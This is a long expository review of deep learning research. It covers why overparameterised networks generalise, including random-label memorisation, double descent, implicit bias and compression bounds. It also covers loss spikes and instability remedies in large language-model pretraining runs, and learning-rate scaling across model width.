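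The networks did so easily. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for a small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters:

| Training labels | Explicit regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Weight decay and random cropping | 100% | 89.1% |
| True | None | 100% | 85.8% |
| Random | None | 100% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, guessing would score 10%. Memorising the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones, and the networks could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a full-sized Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, each described by d numbers. That is about 102,000 weights for CIFAR-10 with the images cropped as in these experiments.

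The result counts against any explanation based on capacity alone. The network, its size and the training method were the same in the last two rows of the table, yet the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The size of the gap must therefore depend on the data as well. Gradient descent is also not limited to a small, simple subset of the functions a network can represent, because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a method with that limit could not have fitted the random labels.

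Explicit regularisation did not explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues correctly describe it as "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation, because networks without it still did far better than chance. But it improved results substantially on ImageNet, where test accuracy fell from 77.8% to 59.8% when they removed all of it. Data augmentation alone, which trains on altered copies of the images, brought accuracy back to 73.0%. On this evidence, regularisation still matters in practice when the set of images is limited.

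The experiment also shows that optimisation and generalisation need separate explanations, because the networks were easy to train even when they were useless on new data.

### The second descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) studied how test error changes as a network grows, which Zhang and colleagues had not done. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits, making the layer wider each time. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters (only about 50 hidden units), or one parameter for each of the ten outputs on each of the 4,000 images. At this size, called the interpolation threshold, the network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. Test error fell again in wider networks. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent and found it in other kinds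 of model too, often with the lowest error beyond the peak.

They suspected that many ImageNet networks were still below the threshold, because the same count of one parameter per output per image would put it at around a billion parameters. That count is probably too crude, because the Inception network that memorised 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet has fewer than 25 million parameters.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, including Sutskever, looked for the pattern in more modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained residual networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) for 4,000 epochs, mostly without weight decay or dropout (which switches off random units during training). When they gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 images a wrong label, test error peaked clearly near the threshold. With clean labels, the peak flattened into a plateau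 on CIFAR-10 but remained on CIFAR-100. Test error also peaked for small transformers trained to translate between languages.

The threshold depends on the whole training procedure, not just on the parameter count. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a procedure can fit with almost no training error. Longer training raises this number, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run, with test error falling, rising and falling again. More data moves the peak towards larger networks. A transformer that was well past the peak with 4,000 sentence pairs could be at the peak with 18,000 and translate worse.

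At the threshold, there is essentially only one way for a network to fit the training data, and that fit may be contorted. A much larger network can fit the same data in many ways, some of them smooth. The blog post *Deep Double Descent* (Windows on Theory, 2019) gives the example of a polynomial of degree 1,000. When fitted by gradient descent, it passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely.

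Double descent is easy to produce in an experiment but rarer in practice. Most of the double descent effects disappeared when Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training early, at the best moment, although residual networks on CIFAR-100 still had a peak in test error. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests early stopping as a possible reason.

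### A case small enough to calculate

Linear regression has the same peak, and *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives an exact formula for the error. Suppose we have n = 100 examples and predict a number from p input variables, or features. The features are independent and random with variance 1, and the answers contain noise of variance σ². Below the threshold, we choose the coefficients that give the smallest squared error. Above it, infinitely many choices fit perfectly, and we take the one with the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squared coefficients).

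Assume for now that the model includes every feature that matters. Fitting the noise then adds this much to the test error:

variance term = σ²p / (n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2

variance term = σ²n / (p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2

With 100 examples and 90 features, the expected error is 90σ²/9, or 10σ². With 110 features it is 100σ²/9, about 11σ², and with 1,000 it is 100σ²/899, about 0.11σ². From 99 to 101 features, it is infinite. Near this threshold, some combinations of features hardly vary across the examples, so fitting the noise along them requires very large coefficients. With 1,000 features, the model can fit the same noise with small changes to many coefficients.

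If variance were the only concern, the largest model would be the best. But above the threshold there is also a bias term:

bias term = (1 − n/p) × ‖β‖²

Here ‖β‖², the sum of the squared true coefficients, measures the strength of the signal. A hundred examples can determine only 100 directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the smallest-norm solution is zero in all the others. On average, it recovers a tenth of the signal.

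Whether the larger model predicts better depends on how the signal is spread across the features. The table compares two cases, both with ‖β‖² = 25σ². In one, 20 features carry the whole signal and every model includes them. In the other, 1,000 features share the signal equally and each model uses a random selection of them, so the features it leaves out act as extra noise. All figures are multiples of σ², and the totals include the unavoidable error of 1.

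| Features (p) | Variance term, nothing relevant left out | Bias term, nothing relevant left out | Total error, 20 features carry the signal | Total error, 1,000 features share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 32 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 261 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 282 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 22.5 | 23.6 | 23.6 |

When the signal is spread out, the largest model is the best of the four, although it barely beats always predicting zero, which has an error of 26. When someone already knows which 20 features matter, adding 980 useless ones makes the error almost 19 times larger. Belkin and colleagues regard the spread-out case as closer to everyday machine learning, where there are many features and each is weak.

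Better regularisation can remove the peak. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, studied the same kind of regression with an L2 penalty, λ times the sum of squared coefficients. When the features are independent with equal variance, the best value is

λ = pσ² / ‖β‖²

For p = n = 100 and the signal strength used in the table, λ is 4, and the expected error drops from infinity to about 5.5σ². Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, with the best penalty, adding examples never increases the expected error in this setting. They proved the same for increasing model size when each model is fitted to a random projection of the inputs, so that a larger model captures more of the signal. In experiments, tuning the penalty also reduced or removed the peak in convolutional image classifiers. However, they also constructed a data distribution for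 which adding examples increases the expected error even with the best penalty.

The penalty doesn't fix the model with 980 useless features either. Even at the best λ, 40, the error is about 23.6σ², because the penalty treats useful and useless features alike. So the overfitting reading can't be a general mathematical truth. It may well hold for neural networks on natural data, but only because of something about the networks and the data.

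### Choosing among perfect fits

Past the threshold, many solutions fit the training data equally well, and the puzzle is why training tends to select a good one. A popular answer is the implicit bias of gradient descent, an unprogrammed preference for certain solutions that results from how the method updates the weights. Zhang and colleagues show how this works in a linear model. If the weights start at zero, every step adds a multiple of a training example, so the final weights are a linear combination of the examples. Only one such combination fits the data exactly, and it is the solution with the smallest norm.

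In a linear model, the weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit a single example with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent can move only along the direction (1, 2), so it ends at the weights (1, 2), whose squares sum to 5, compared with 25 for (5, 0).

Larger models can offer solutions with smaller norms. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 40 random features and then with 4,000, the norm, adjusted for the number of features, fell from about 695 to 159 and the curve became visibly smoother. But a smaller norm doesn't always mean a better model. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits before fitting a linear model, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. The argument about starting from zero also applies only to linear models, and deep networks are not linear in their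 weights.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the puzzle is exaggerated. On this view, a learner can have any number of parameters, provided it has a soft preference for simple solutions among those that fit. Wilson's example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x, so that training uses the higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data. A 150th-order version fits simple data sensibly and can also fit pure noise, much as the image classifiers did. On three test problems, a 15th-order version did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, whatever the amount of data. Such a penalty would also have helped in the regression with 20 useful features, if we had known which features to penalise more.

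Wilson's formal argument uses a bound that is decades old. If a trained model compresses to C bits, using a coding scheme fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a classifier that compresses to 8,000 bits has a test error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. But 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that has memorised them cannot be expected to compress to fewer. The square root then exceeds 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. It therefore distinguishes these two cases, which capacity could not. Wilson reports that bounds of this kind guarantee a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters.

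Wilson also doubts that the implicit bias of stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches, is necessary. Networks trained on the exact gradient have done nearly as well. In another experiment, researchers drew random weights until they found a set with low training loss, and these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This is feasible only for small problems, but it is evidence against attributing good generalisation entirely to gradient descent. Wilson instead proposes that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, and increasingly so as networks grow.

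Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling these solutions simple does not explain why they predict well. How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and the compression bound is tight only if the network happens to have a short description in the chosen code. Wilson answers with evidence that neural networks and real-world data both tend towards patterns with short descriptions, and that larger language models do so more strongly. Sterkenburg and colleagues would count this as an assumption about the world that still needs justifying.

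An engineer can compress a finished network and check the guarantee, but nobody can yet derive in advance that a network ten times larger will compress as well, which limits the bound's use in forecasts of model size. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models tend towards compressible solutions. Researchers agree more widely that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) replotted double descent against a measure of how flexibly the model predicts, and the two halves of the curve became two ordinary U-shapes covering a similar range.

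### Language models that read each text about once

Large language models have avoided overfitting mainly because they rarely see the same text more than a few times, rather than because of double descent or simplicity. By contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues trained their residual networks on every image 4,000 times. When every batch is new, the loss on that batch just before the model learns from it is a test loss, so training and test loss must agree, apart from chance, however many parameters the model has.

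Xiao places these language models on the far left of the classical curve, where the model is much too small for its data and training and test error both still fall as it grows. The bias-variance trade-off predicts that enlarging such a model will help, so the steady improvement of language models with size is not evidence against it.

Like the L2 penalty, other rules that engineers learned from small datasets can stop working in pretraining. One is to use nearly the highest learning rate at which training remains stable, because the noisier steps seem to lead to solutions that generalise better. Xiao confirmed this rule for a residual network on CIFAR-10, but for language models the best learning rate was far below the stable maximum, even after Xiao changed the optimiser and removed weight decay or warm-up.

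Small batches are another example. On ImageNet, with the number of epochs fixed, networks trained with smaller batches fit the training images less well but did better on new ones. Xiao then trained language models of 19 million and 151 million parameters with batches of 16 to 1,024 sequences, tuning the learning rate for each batch size. Intermediate batch sizes gave the lowest loss. Noise from small batches can still hinder optimisation, and in these runs there was no overfitting for it to prevent.

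In one of Xiao's examples of a scaling law crossover, a set of changes that included a different activation function, stronger weight decay and rescaled gradients lowered the loss in small language models. The advantage disappeared at around 2 to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and beyond that the original recipe was better. Xiao could not explain the reversal. Scaling laws fitted to the runs below 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP predicted the crossover at 4 to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than ten times the compute at which it happened.

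## Loss spikes and divergence in large pretraining runs

Pretraining a large language model takes weeks or months, during which the loss can spike or diverge. So far, the published records support the view that large runs can be kept stable, since developers finished training every large model described below. However, they had to intervene repeatedly in several of the runs, and researchers can only partially explain why the loss spikes.

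### PaLM and OPT-175B

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022, took about two months to train. Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led the training, described its loss spikes in a workshop talk summarised in Teague's unofficial notes, *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022). The spikes seemed to coincide with particular batches of data. When one occurred, the team stopped the run, returned to a checkpoint from before the spike (a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages) and skipped a few batches.

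This remedy can work even if nothing is wrong with the skipped data, because skipping also changes the state the network is in when it trains on each later batch. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the PaLM team tested this by replaying the same batches from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur. Bad data alone cannot have caused the spikes, so cleaning the data would not have been enough to prevent them.

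Meta's OPT-175B, from the same year, was harder to train. According to Teague's notes on a talk by Susan Zhang of Meta, five engineers had about 1,000 graphics processors for three months, for a run that needed 33 days of continuous computing. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. During the eleventh attempt, which was the first serious one, and the attempts that followed, they lowered the clipping threshold, changed the activation function and restarted many times. They finished after three months. A smaller companion model, with 66 billion parameters, was even less stable.

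Optimisation caused only part of the delay. The team also found a fault in the code that split the model across processors, and it had to keep spare processors ready because the hardware kept failing. *MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes dozens of restarts in the OPT-175B log and attributes them to both hardware failures and exploding gradients. The three months are therefore a poor measure of how hard the network was to optimise.

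### Two generations of published logs

The most detailed records come from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which publishes its training logs. Its K2 models are unrelated to Kimi K2, a Chinese model.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Monitoring software compared the loss over the most recent steps with two thresholds. It rolled the run back only if the loss had stayed above the lower threshold throughout, which ruled out brief spikes, and had exceeded the higher one at least once, which ruled out harmless plateaus. The team let narrow spikes pass because they often correct themselves and every rollback wastes compute, but wide spikes sometimes damaged the model's later performance on other tasks.

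To count spikes after the run, the institute used a relative measure:

z = (loss − recent median loss) / (1.4826 × recent typical deviation)

The typical deviation is the median distance between the loss and its running median, over a window of 1% of the run. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike begins when z exceeds 5. In one spike from a later model, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 and z reached about 15. For that model, a rise to about 0.95 would already count as a spike. Many of the counted spikes are small.

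*K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same measure to six newer models. It distinguishes a restart, which resumes from the latest checkpoint and loses at most 250 steps, from a rollback, which resumes from an earlier one. Either one leaves a discarded branch, a stretch of training that is not part of the final model's history. The institute trained the largest model in two phases with different data.

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Spikes in the final history | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Share of all spikes in first 40% of run |
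|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 5.0 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 91% |
| 3.7B | 21.9 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 7B | 21.9 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 43% |
| 32B | 21.9 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 52% |
| 36B mixture of experts | 21.9 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 67% |
| 375B mixture of experts, phase 1 | 7.1 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 49% |
| 375B mixture of experts, phase 2 | 8.0 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 62% |

Instability does not rise steadily with size. The 7B model had four times as many spikes in its final history as the 32B model, although the two trained on the same batches in the same order. The 3.7B model had more than seven times as many spikes as the 36B model, and these two also shared their batches, so data alone cannot explain either difference.

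The 375B model needed the most rollbacks per token, about four per trillion in phase 1, compared with two for the 7B model and fewer than one for the others. Its size may not be the reason. The institute gave the four models from 3.7B to 36B a modified form of RMSNorm that normalises the signal in smaller groups, and found that this made training much more stable. Ordinary RMSNorm lets a single value in the 375B model reach about 78, while the grouped version limits it to about 36 in the 32B model. But the 7B model had an even lower limit, 32, and was still the second least stable of the six.

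K2-V2, whose learning rate fell gradually, had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40% of training. So did the 0.9B model, the only one of the six with a falling learning rate. The other five kept the learning rate at its peak and had spikes throughout the run. The institute suspects that the constant learning rate is why their spikes continued. This is plausible, but the institute did not train two otherwise identical models on different schedules.

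Half of the spikes in the 375B model's final phase 1 history lasted four steps or fewer. One of the severe spikes began at step 84,114, on a branch that the institute later discarded. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. After a rollback to step 82,001, the run passed the same point without trouble. The gradient norm was not a useful warning sign because it rose only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have been under way. Gradient clipping did not prevent the spikes, although it was active throughout and reduced the gradient norm on about 1.5% of phase 1 steps.

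The worst stretch came near the end of phase 1. Around step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18, and the software resumed the run from step 199,500. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. Only a rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point. More spikes followed a few hundred steps later, and the software resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before engineers rolled back to step 200,000.

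This episode complements PaLM's replay test. The spike usually recurred when training resumed from the same state, but not when it restarted from an earlier one. The simplest explanation is that the network had entered a fragile state in which ordinary data could destabilise it, and that going back far enough let training follow a slightly different path. The institute deliberately lets the software keep retrying, because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint.

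After pretraining, the institute trained the 375B model for another 57,000 steps on longer texts, mostly at a lower learning rate. The spikes were smaller and the rollbacks shallower. There were three rollbacks, about the same rate per step as in phase 2.

### Models with a trillion parameters

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI pretrained a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, on 15.5 trillion tokens with "zero loss spike". Moonshot probably did not count the small jumps that the institute's measure includes, so its zero is not directly comparable with the institute's hundreds. Even so, the institute's 375B model needed 40 rollbacks, although it has fewer total and active parameters than Kimi K2. The training recipe seems to matter more than size, at least in this size range.

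A year later, another Chinese company, DeepSeek, had serious trouble with a somewhat larger model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "notable instability challenges" in training two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters. Rollbacks stopped the spikes only temporarily. The spikes always coincided with extreme values in the expert blocks, and the router, which chooses experts for each token, seemed to make those values more likely.

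DeepSeek used two remedies. The first, Anticipatory Routing, chooses the experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters while the rest of the network uses the current one, so the router and the experts no longer change together. It makes training about 20% slower while it is on, so DeepSeek's software turns it on only after a spike and a short rollback, and later turns it off. This keeps the overall slowdown negligible.

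The second remedy limits the values inside each expert. The experts use an activation function called SwiGLU, which multiplies two quantities computed from the same input. If both reach 100, the product is 10,000. DeepSeek capped both at 10, which limits the product to about 100. The company says it does not fully understand why either remedy works. Because it used both in the same runs, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

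*InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on another large mixture-of-experts model, offers better evidence for the cap. The model's developers added the cap partway through training, after obvious spikes that coincided with extreme values in the last few layers. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of a run without the cap.

Kimi (2026) has since announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, so instability has not stopped developers from reaching that size. But total parameter counts exaggerate the scale at which training has been tested, because Kimi K2 and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model use less than a tenth as many parameters for each token as PaLM did in 2022. Their training runs provide little evidence about the stability of a network that uses a trillion parameters for every token.

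### Reproducing the failures in small models

Training a trillion-parameter model repeatedly to find out why it fails is too expensive. Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2023 that small transformers develop some of the same instabilities as large ones when trained at high learning rates. Ren and colleagues write that small models can be used to predict problems at larger scales. Researchers can therefore test a remedy on a network that trains in hours.

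The method has limits. Zhang told the 2022 workshop that many of OPT-175B's problems were hard to reproduce at smaller scales. A high learning rate may also cause failures in a small model that a large model at a normal rate would not have. Most of the evidence about the mechanisms below comes from small models, so it is better evidence of how a run can fail than of why any particular large run did.

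### Growing attention scores

In a transformer, attention layers determine how much each token draws on the others. The layer computes a vector called a query for one token and a vector called a key for each token it might draw on. The product of a query and a key gives a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / sum of e^(sⱼ) over all tokens j

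*论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025) ("Paper walkthrough: Kimi K2") explains that attention scores can explode if the weights that produce the queries and keys keep growing. With two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of the attention weight, but if the scores differ by 10, it gets 99.995%. When almost all the attention goes to a single token, the loss may spike or diverge. Moonshot met this problem when it applied the Muon optimiser to large mixture-of-experts models.

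Query-key normalisation, or QK-Norm, is the usual remedy. It rescales the queries and keys before multiplying them, so growth in the underlying weights no longer inflates the scores. Chen and colleagues used it in all their experiments to rule out this source of spikes. It did not suit Kimi K2, which saves memory by not constructing full keys when it generates text. Another option, soft-capping, squashes large scores, but *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) points out that it acts only after the product of query and key has become too large.

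Moonshot instead developed QK-Clip, which corrects the weights directly. After each training step, it shrinks the query and key weights of any attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer) whose largest score is above a threshold. If the threshold is 100 and the largest score is 400, halving both sets of weights would bring the score back to 100.

InfoQ (2025) reports that Moonshot checked in smaller experiments that QK-Clip did not harm the loss, then used it with a threshold of 100 for Kimi K2. The largest attention scores gradually fell to a normal range during the run, with no manual adjustment. This is good evidence that QK-Clip controls attention scores, but weaker evidence that it alone accounts for the smooth run, because Moonshot did not train a second trillion-parameter model without it.

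### Adam's lagging averages

Adam divides each step by the square root of v, its running average of squared gradients. When gradients suddenly grow, v takes time to catch up, and the steps are too large in the meantime.

Suppose that a parameter's gradient has been 0.001 for a long time. The average gradient m is then 0.001, v is 0.000001 and each step equals the learning rate η. Now a gradient of 1 arrives. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999:

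m = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

v = 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001001

step = η × 0.1009 / √0.001001 ≈ 3.2η

With β₂ = 0.95, the new squared gradient has a weight of 5% in v instead of 0.1%, so v is about 0.05 and the step is only about 0.45η.

A run of large gradients can produce larger updates than a single one. If the gradient stays at 1, m approaches 1 within a few dozen steps, but v takes thousands when β₂ = 0.999. The updates grow to about 6.6η after 12 steps, so the limit of 3.2η that follows from Kingma and Ba's analysis applies only to an isolated large gradient. With β₂ = 0.95, the updates never exceed about 1.1η. If many parameters receive updates several times too large at once, the loss can jump, and the next gradients may be larger still.

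The lower setting is now common. The institute used β₂ = 0.95 for all six of its newer models, and DeepSeek used it for the parts of its models trained with AdamW. The 375B model still needed 40 rollbacks, so the lag can't be the only cause of spikes, and with this setting it is probably not the main one.

### Rounding errors

Developers train large models with low-precision numbers to save time and memory. The usual format, BF16, keeps about eight binary digits of each number. The values it can represent are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, 0.5 apart between 64 and 128, and 4 apart between 512 and 1,024. Scores of 100.1 and 100.2 both round to 100.

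OPT-175B was trained using an older format, FP16, which cannot represent very small numbers. Engineers multiply the loss by a scaling factor so that small gradients do not round to zero. According to Zhang, problems with this factor often preceded an instability, and the team's decision not to use BF16 was an oversight.

BF16 has its own problems. In InfiX-V1, calculating the tokens' positions in BF16 caused noticeably more spikes early in training. Rounding could also make two experts' scores equal and send a token to the wrong expert. Counts of the tokens each expert received could be inaccurate too, because BF16 cannot represent every whole number above 256.

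Chen and colleagues studied how rounding can end a training run that seems healthy. A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but when the scores are large, rounding erases the small differences between them that the prediction depends on.

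Adam tends to make the scores drift in this way. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the gradients for one column of the output weights might be −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These gradients always add up to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the correct answer each add up to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average weight unchanged. But Adam's first step moves every weight by the learning rate η, regardless of the size of its gradient. The weights change by +η, −η and −η, so their average falls by η/3. Over a long run, such changes can carry all the scores far from zero.

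To test whether rounding was responsible, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the compute-optimal amount for that size, and varied only the precision of the last layer. Models that stored and calculated everything in that layer in BF16 failed first, and those that calculated in BF16 but stored the weights in 32 bits failed later. With 32 bits for both, none of the five runs failed. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Chen and colleagues call these failures time-bomb spikes because they come after a long period of normal training and the run does not recover.

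Three cheaper remedies also prevented the failures. One, called z-loss, adds a small penalty when the scores move far from zero:

penalty = λ × (log Z)², where Z is the sum of e^(score) over the vocabulary

Another subtracts the average from the output weights after every step. The third, which Chen and colleagues propose, trains the last layer by gradient descent with momentum and keeps AdamW for the rest. All three kept the rounding error small.

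Changing the precision changed when the runs failed, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. But the runs used a learning rate of 0.1, about 700 times that of the institute's 375B model. Chen and colleagues accept that the results may not fully transfer to spikes in larger models under normal conditions.

They also looked at faster spikes, from which the loss recovers. In a model with 162 million parameters, ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well overall. In the most extreme case, the model put nearly all its probability on the wrong ending for the word "Commandery", for a loss of 610. Replacing the preceding token with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. Skipping whole batches only delayed the next spike. It helped to give the network's RMSNorm layers a learned scale, a small change that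 many modern models already include. All five runs with this change were smooth, while all five without it had spikes. Like PaLM's replay test, this suggests that data triggers a spike only when the network is already vulnerable.

Limited precision can also stall training without a spike. Near the end of K2-V2's run, the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak. The institute suspected that the updates had become too small for the number format, and stopped lowering the learning rate.

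### Falling stable rank

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, s₁, s₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Its stable rank measures how evenly they are spread:

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …) / s₁²

A matrix with four singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 4. If the values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 1.03, because nearly all the stretching happens in one direction. If the sum of squares stays fixed while the stable rank falls from 4 to 1, the largest singular value doubles.

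Ren and colleagues found that stable rank dropped sharply before training failed in a transformer with 5 million parameters. At the same time, neighbouring layers became aligned, so that the direction one layer stretched most was increasingly the direction the next layer stretched most too. Let M be the least that any layer stretches a signal in its strongest direction, and a the alignment between neighbouring layers, from 0 to 1. Ren and colleagues prove that L layers together can stretch a signal by at least

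(aM)^L / a

In a network of 24 layers with a = 0.8, this lower bound does not imply an exploding gradient when M is 1.2, since aM is 0.96. If M rises to 1.5, aM is 1.2 and the bound is about 99. The gradient can then explode, much as signals did in early deep networks, although here training brought the weights to this state, rather than careless initialisation.

Their remedy, MSign, periodically makes all of a matrix's non-zero singular values equal and then restores the matrix's overall size. They tested it on four models of 5 million to 3 billion parameters. All four failed under AdamW but trained normally when MSign was applied every 100 steps. Applying it only to the attention layers prevented failure, but applying it only to the other layers did not. It slowed training by 4.6% to 6.7% in the three larger models.

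The experiments make a good case that falling stable rank can lead to failure, though Ren and colleagues do not claim that it explains every failure. Their explanation of why the rank falls is weaker, because the proof assumes an unusually close alignment between the weights, inputs and gradients. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than the models developers most need to protect.

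### The cost of instability

Defenders of the view that training is stable can reply that developers handle spikes routinely. They save checkpoints, detect instability automatically and repeat some training steps. It is hard to establish how much training they repeat because reports seldom give the total number of discarded steps.

The institute's logs allow a rough estimate of the total number of steps discarded. By definition, each rollback discards more than 250 steps, and the report gives the deepest rollback for each model. The total is lowest if all the other rollbacks discarded just over 250 steps, and highest if they were all as deep as the deepest one for their model.

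| Model | Lowest possible loss, as a share of the final run | Highest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 3.7B | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 7B | 3.0% | 86% |
| 32B | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 36B mixture of experts | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 375B mixture of experts | 3.9% | 36% |

The highest figures for the 7B and 375B models are almost certainly far too high, because their deepest rollbacks were probably exceptional. But even an extra 36% would hardly matter to a forecaster who expects training budgets to grow tenfold.

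These figures exclude restarts, which lose at most 250 steps each. The institute does not separate restarts caused by spikes from those caused by hardware faults, which are not evidence about optimisation. Some rollbacks may also have had causes other than spikes, since only 35 of the 375B model's 40 rollbacks followed a spike.

Preventing failures can take more training time than recovering from them. A permanent slowdown of 5%, about what MSign causes, would have added more time than the rollbacks did in four of the six models. It might have saved time overall for the 7B and 375B models. This favours remedies that barely slow training, such as QK-Clip and z-loss, and ones that developers can turn on when needed, such as Anticipatory Routing.

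For the resource reading, whether the compute lost to failures rises with model size matters more than how much is lost now. The institute's largest model probably lost the most compute, and DeepSeek found that rollbacks alone were no longer enough. But Kimi K2 was larger than the institute's model and apparently needed no rescue. These runs are too few and too different to show a trend, though they make it unlikely that failures become unmanageable at a few trillion total parameters.

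Training logs don't record all the efficiency that developers give up for stability. Panellists at the 2022 workshop compared the largest training runs to rocket launches. Developers get one chance, so they may accept slightly less efficient training to lower the risk of divergence. The simplest way is to choose a lower learning rate, which usually makes training slower. Two developers could therefore report equally smooth runs even though one used much more compute to reach the same loss.

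## Learning rate, batch size, depth and optimiser as models grow

Optimisation is solved in the efficiency sense if current methods reach nearly the lowest loss that the compute and data allow. Training logs alone cannot show whether they do. If they did, a developer could enlarge a network and know in advance which settings to use, and a new optimiser would save almost no compute. Since 2021, researchers have made settings much easier to choose, but the choice is still not automatic. They have also found an optimiser that usually beats AdamW, though they disagree about how much compute it saves.

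### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A learning rate that suits a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one. To see why, take a hidden layer with n inputs, each about 1 in size. Every output of the layer is a sum of n terms:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights start random with variance 1/n. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the output is about 1 in size at any width.

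The changes that training makes do not cancel. The gradient for weight wⱼ is δxⱼ, where δ is the rate at which the loss rises with the output. Adam's first step moves every weight by about η, against the sign of its gradient, so the sign of each change depends on the sign of the input it multiplies. All n changes then push the output in the same direction:

change in output ≈ ηn

With a learning rate η of 0.001, one step changes the output by about 0.26 at a width of 256. At a width of 4,096, it changes the output by about 4.1, which is much larger than the original signal. To keep the change the same at every width n, engineers have to make η proportional to 1/n, so a network 16 times as wide needs one sixteenth of the learning rate.

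This is the rule for hidden layers under Adam in maximal update parametrisation (muP), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. The first layer keeps the same learning rate because its number of inputs does not grow with the network's width, and the last layer starts with smaller weights than usual. With these rules, a developer can tune the learning rate on a narrow network, which is cheaper to train, and calculate the rate for a wide one. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives similar rules for several other optimisers.

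### How well the settings carry over

There is good evidence that learning rates transfer across width. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves it for simplified networks without activation functions, and many experiments have found it in transformers. But the scaling rules depend on the architecture. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found no transfer in nGPT, a transformer with extra normalisation, but almost perfect transfer in a version with new scaling rules. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether settings transfer when a network becomes deeper.

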